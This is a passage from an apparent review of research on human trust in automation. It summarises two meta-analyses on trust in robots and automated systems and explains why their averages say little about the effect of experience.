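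Dikmen cites Sauer and Chavaillaz (2017), who found that people's trust in an automated system rose even during a period when they didn't use it. If that happens in general, studies of experience need a group that has no contact with the system. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to experience a change that would have happened anyway.

### Pooled studies

Two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, have covered trust in machines. In both, researchers sorted the influences on trust into those that concern the person, the machine and the surroundings.

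Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found 29 studies, published from 1996 to 2010, that measured people's trust in a robot. Ten had usable correlations (69 in all) and 11 had usable experimental comparisons (47 in all). The average correlation with trust was 0.26 across all influences. It was 0.34 for the robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, but only 0.09 for characteristics of the person, where the margin of error included zero.

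*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) widened the search to automation of all kinds. Thirty studies provided 164 comparisons between groups, and 16 provided 63 correlations.

| Kind of influence on trust | Average difference between groups (in standard deviations) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.34 |
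| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The machine | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Too few studies dealt with the surroundings to estimate their effect separately. A difference of 0.49 standard deviations is moderate and would put the average member of one group above about 69% of the other. A correlation of 0.16 is small, since it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in trust. The figures for the person therefore depend heavily on the kind of study. Researchers who compare groups often create the difference themselves, for instance by training only half of the participants, while a correlation usually comes from differences people already have. These existing differences may be smaller, or other differences between people may obscure their effect.

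Neither average estimates the effect of experience. Hancock and colleagues looked for studies of prior experience and expertise, but also of personality, attention and workload, and the 0.09 combines all the usable results about the person. Only ten studies provided correlations on any topic, and only 16 did in the later analysis, so the number that measured experience must have been smaller. Hancock and colleagues add that most research had recorded trust at one moment and not how it develops, so even the studies that measured experience could rarely follow its effects.

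Combining more studies of the same sort would make the average more precise but no easier to interpret. Suppose three studies find a correlation of +0.3 between trust and months of using a machine, and three others find −0.3 between trust and skill at the task. An analysis that grouped all six under "experience" would report an average of zero. Readers could conclude that experience makes no difference to trust, although all six studies found that it does.
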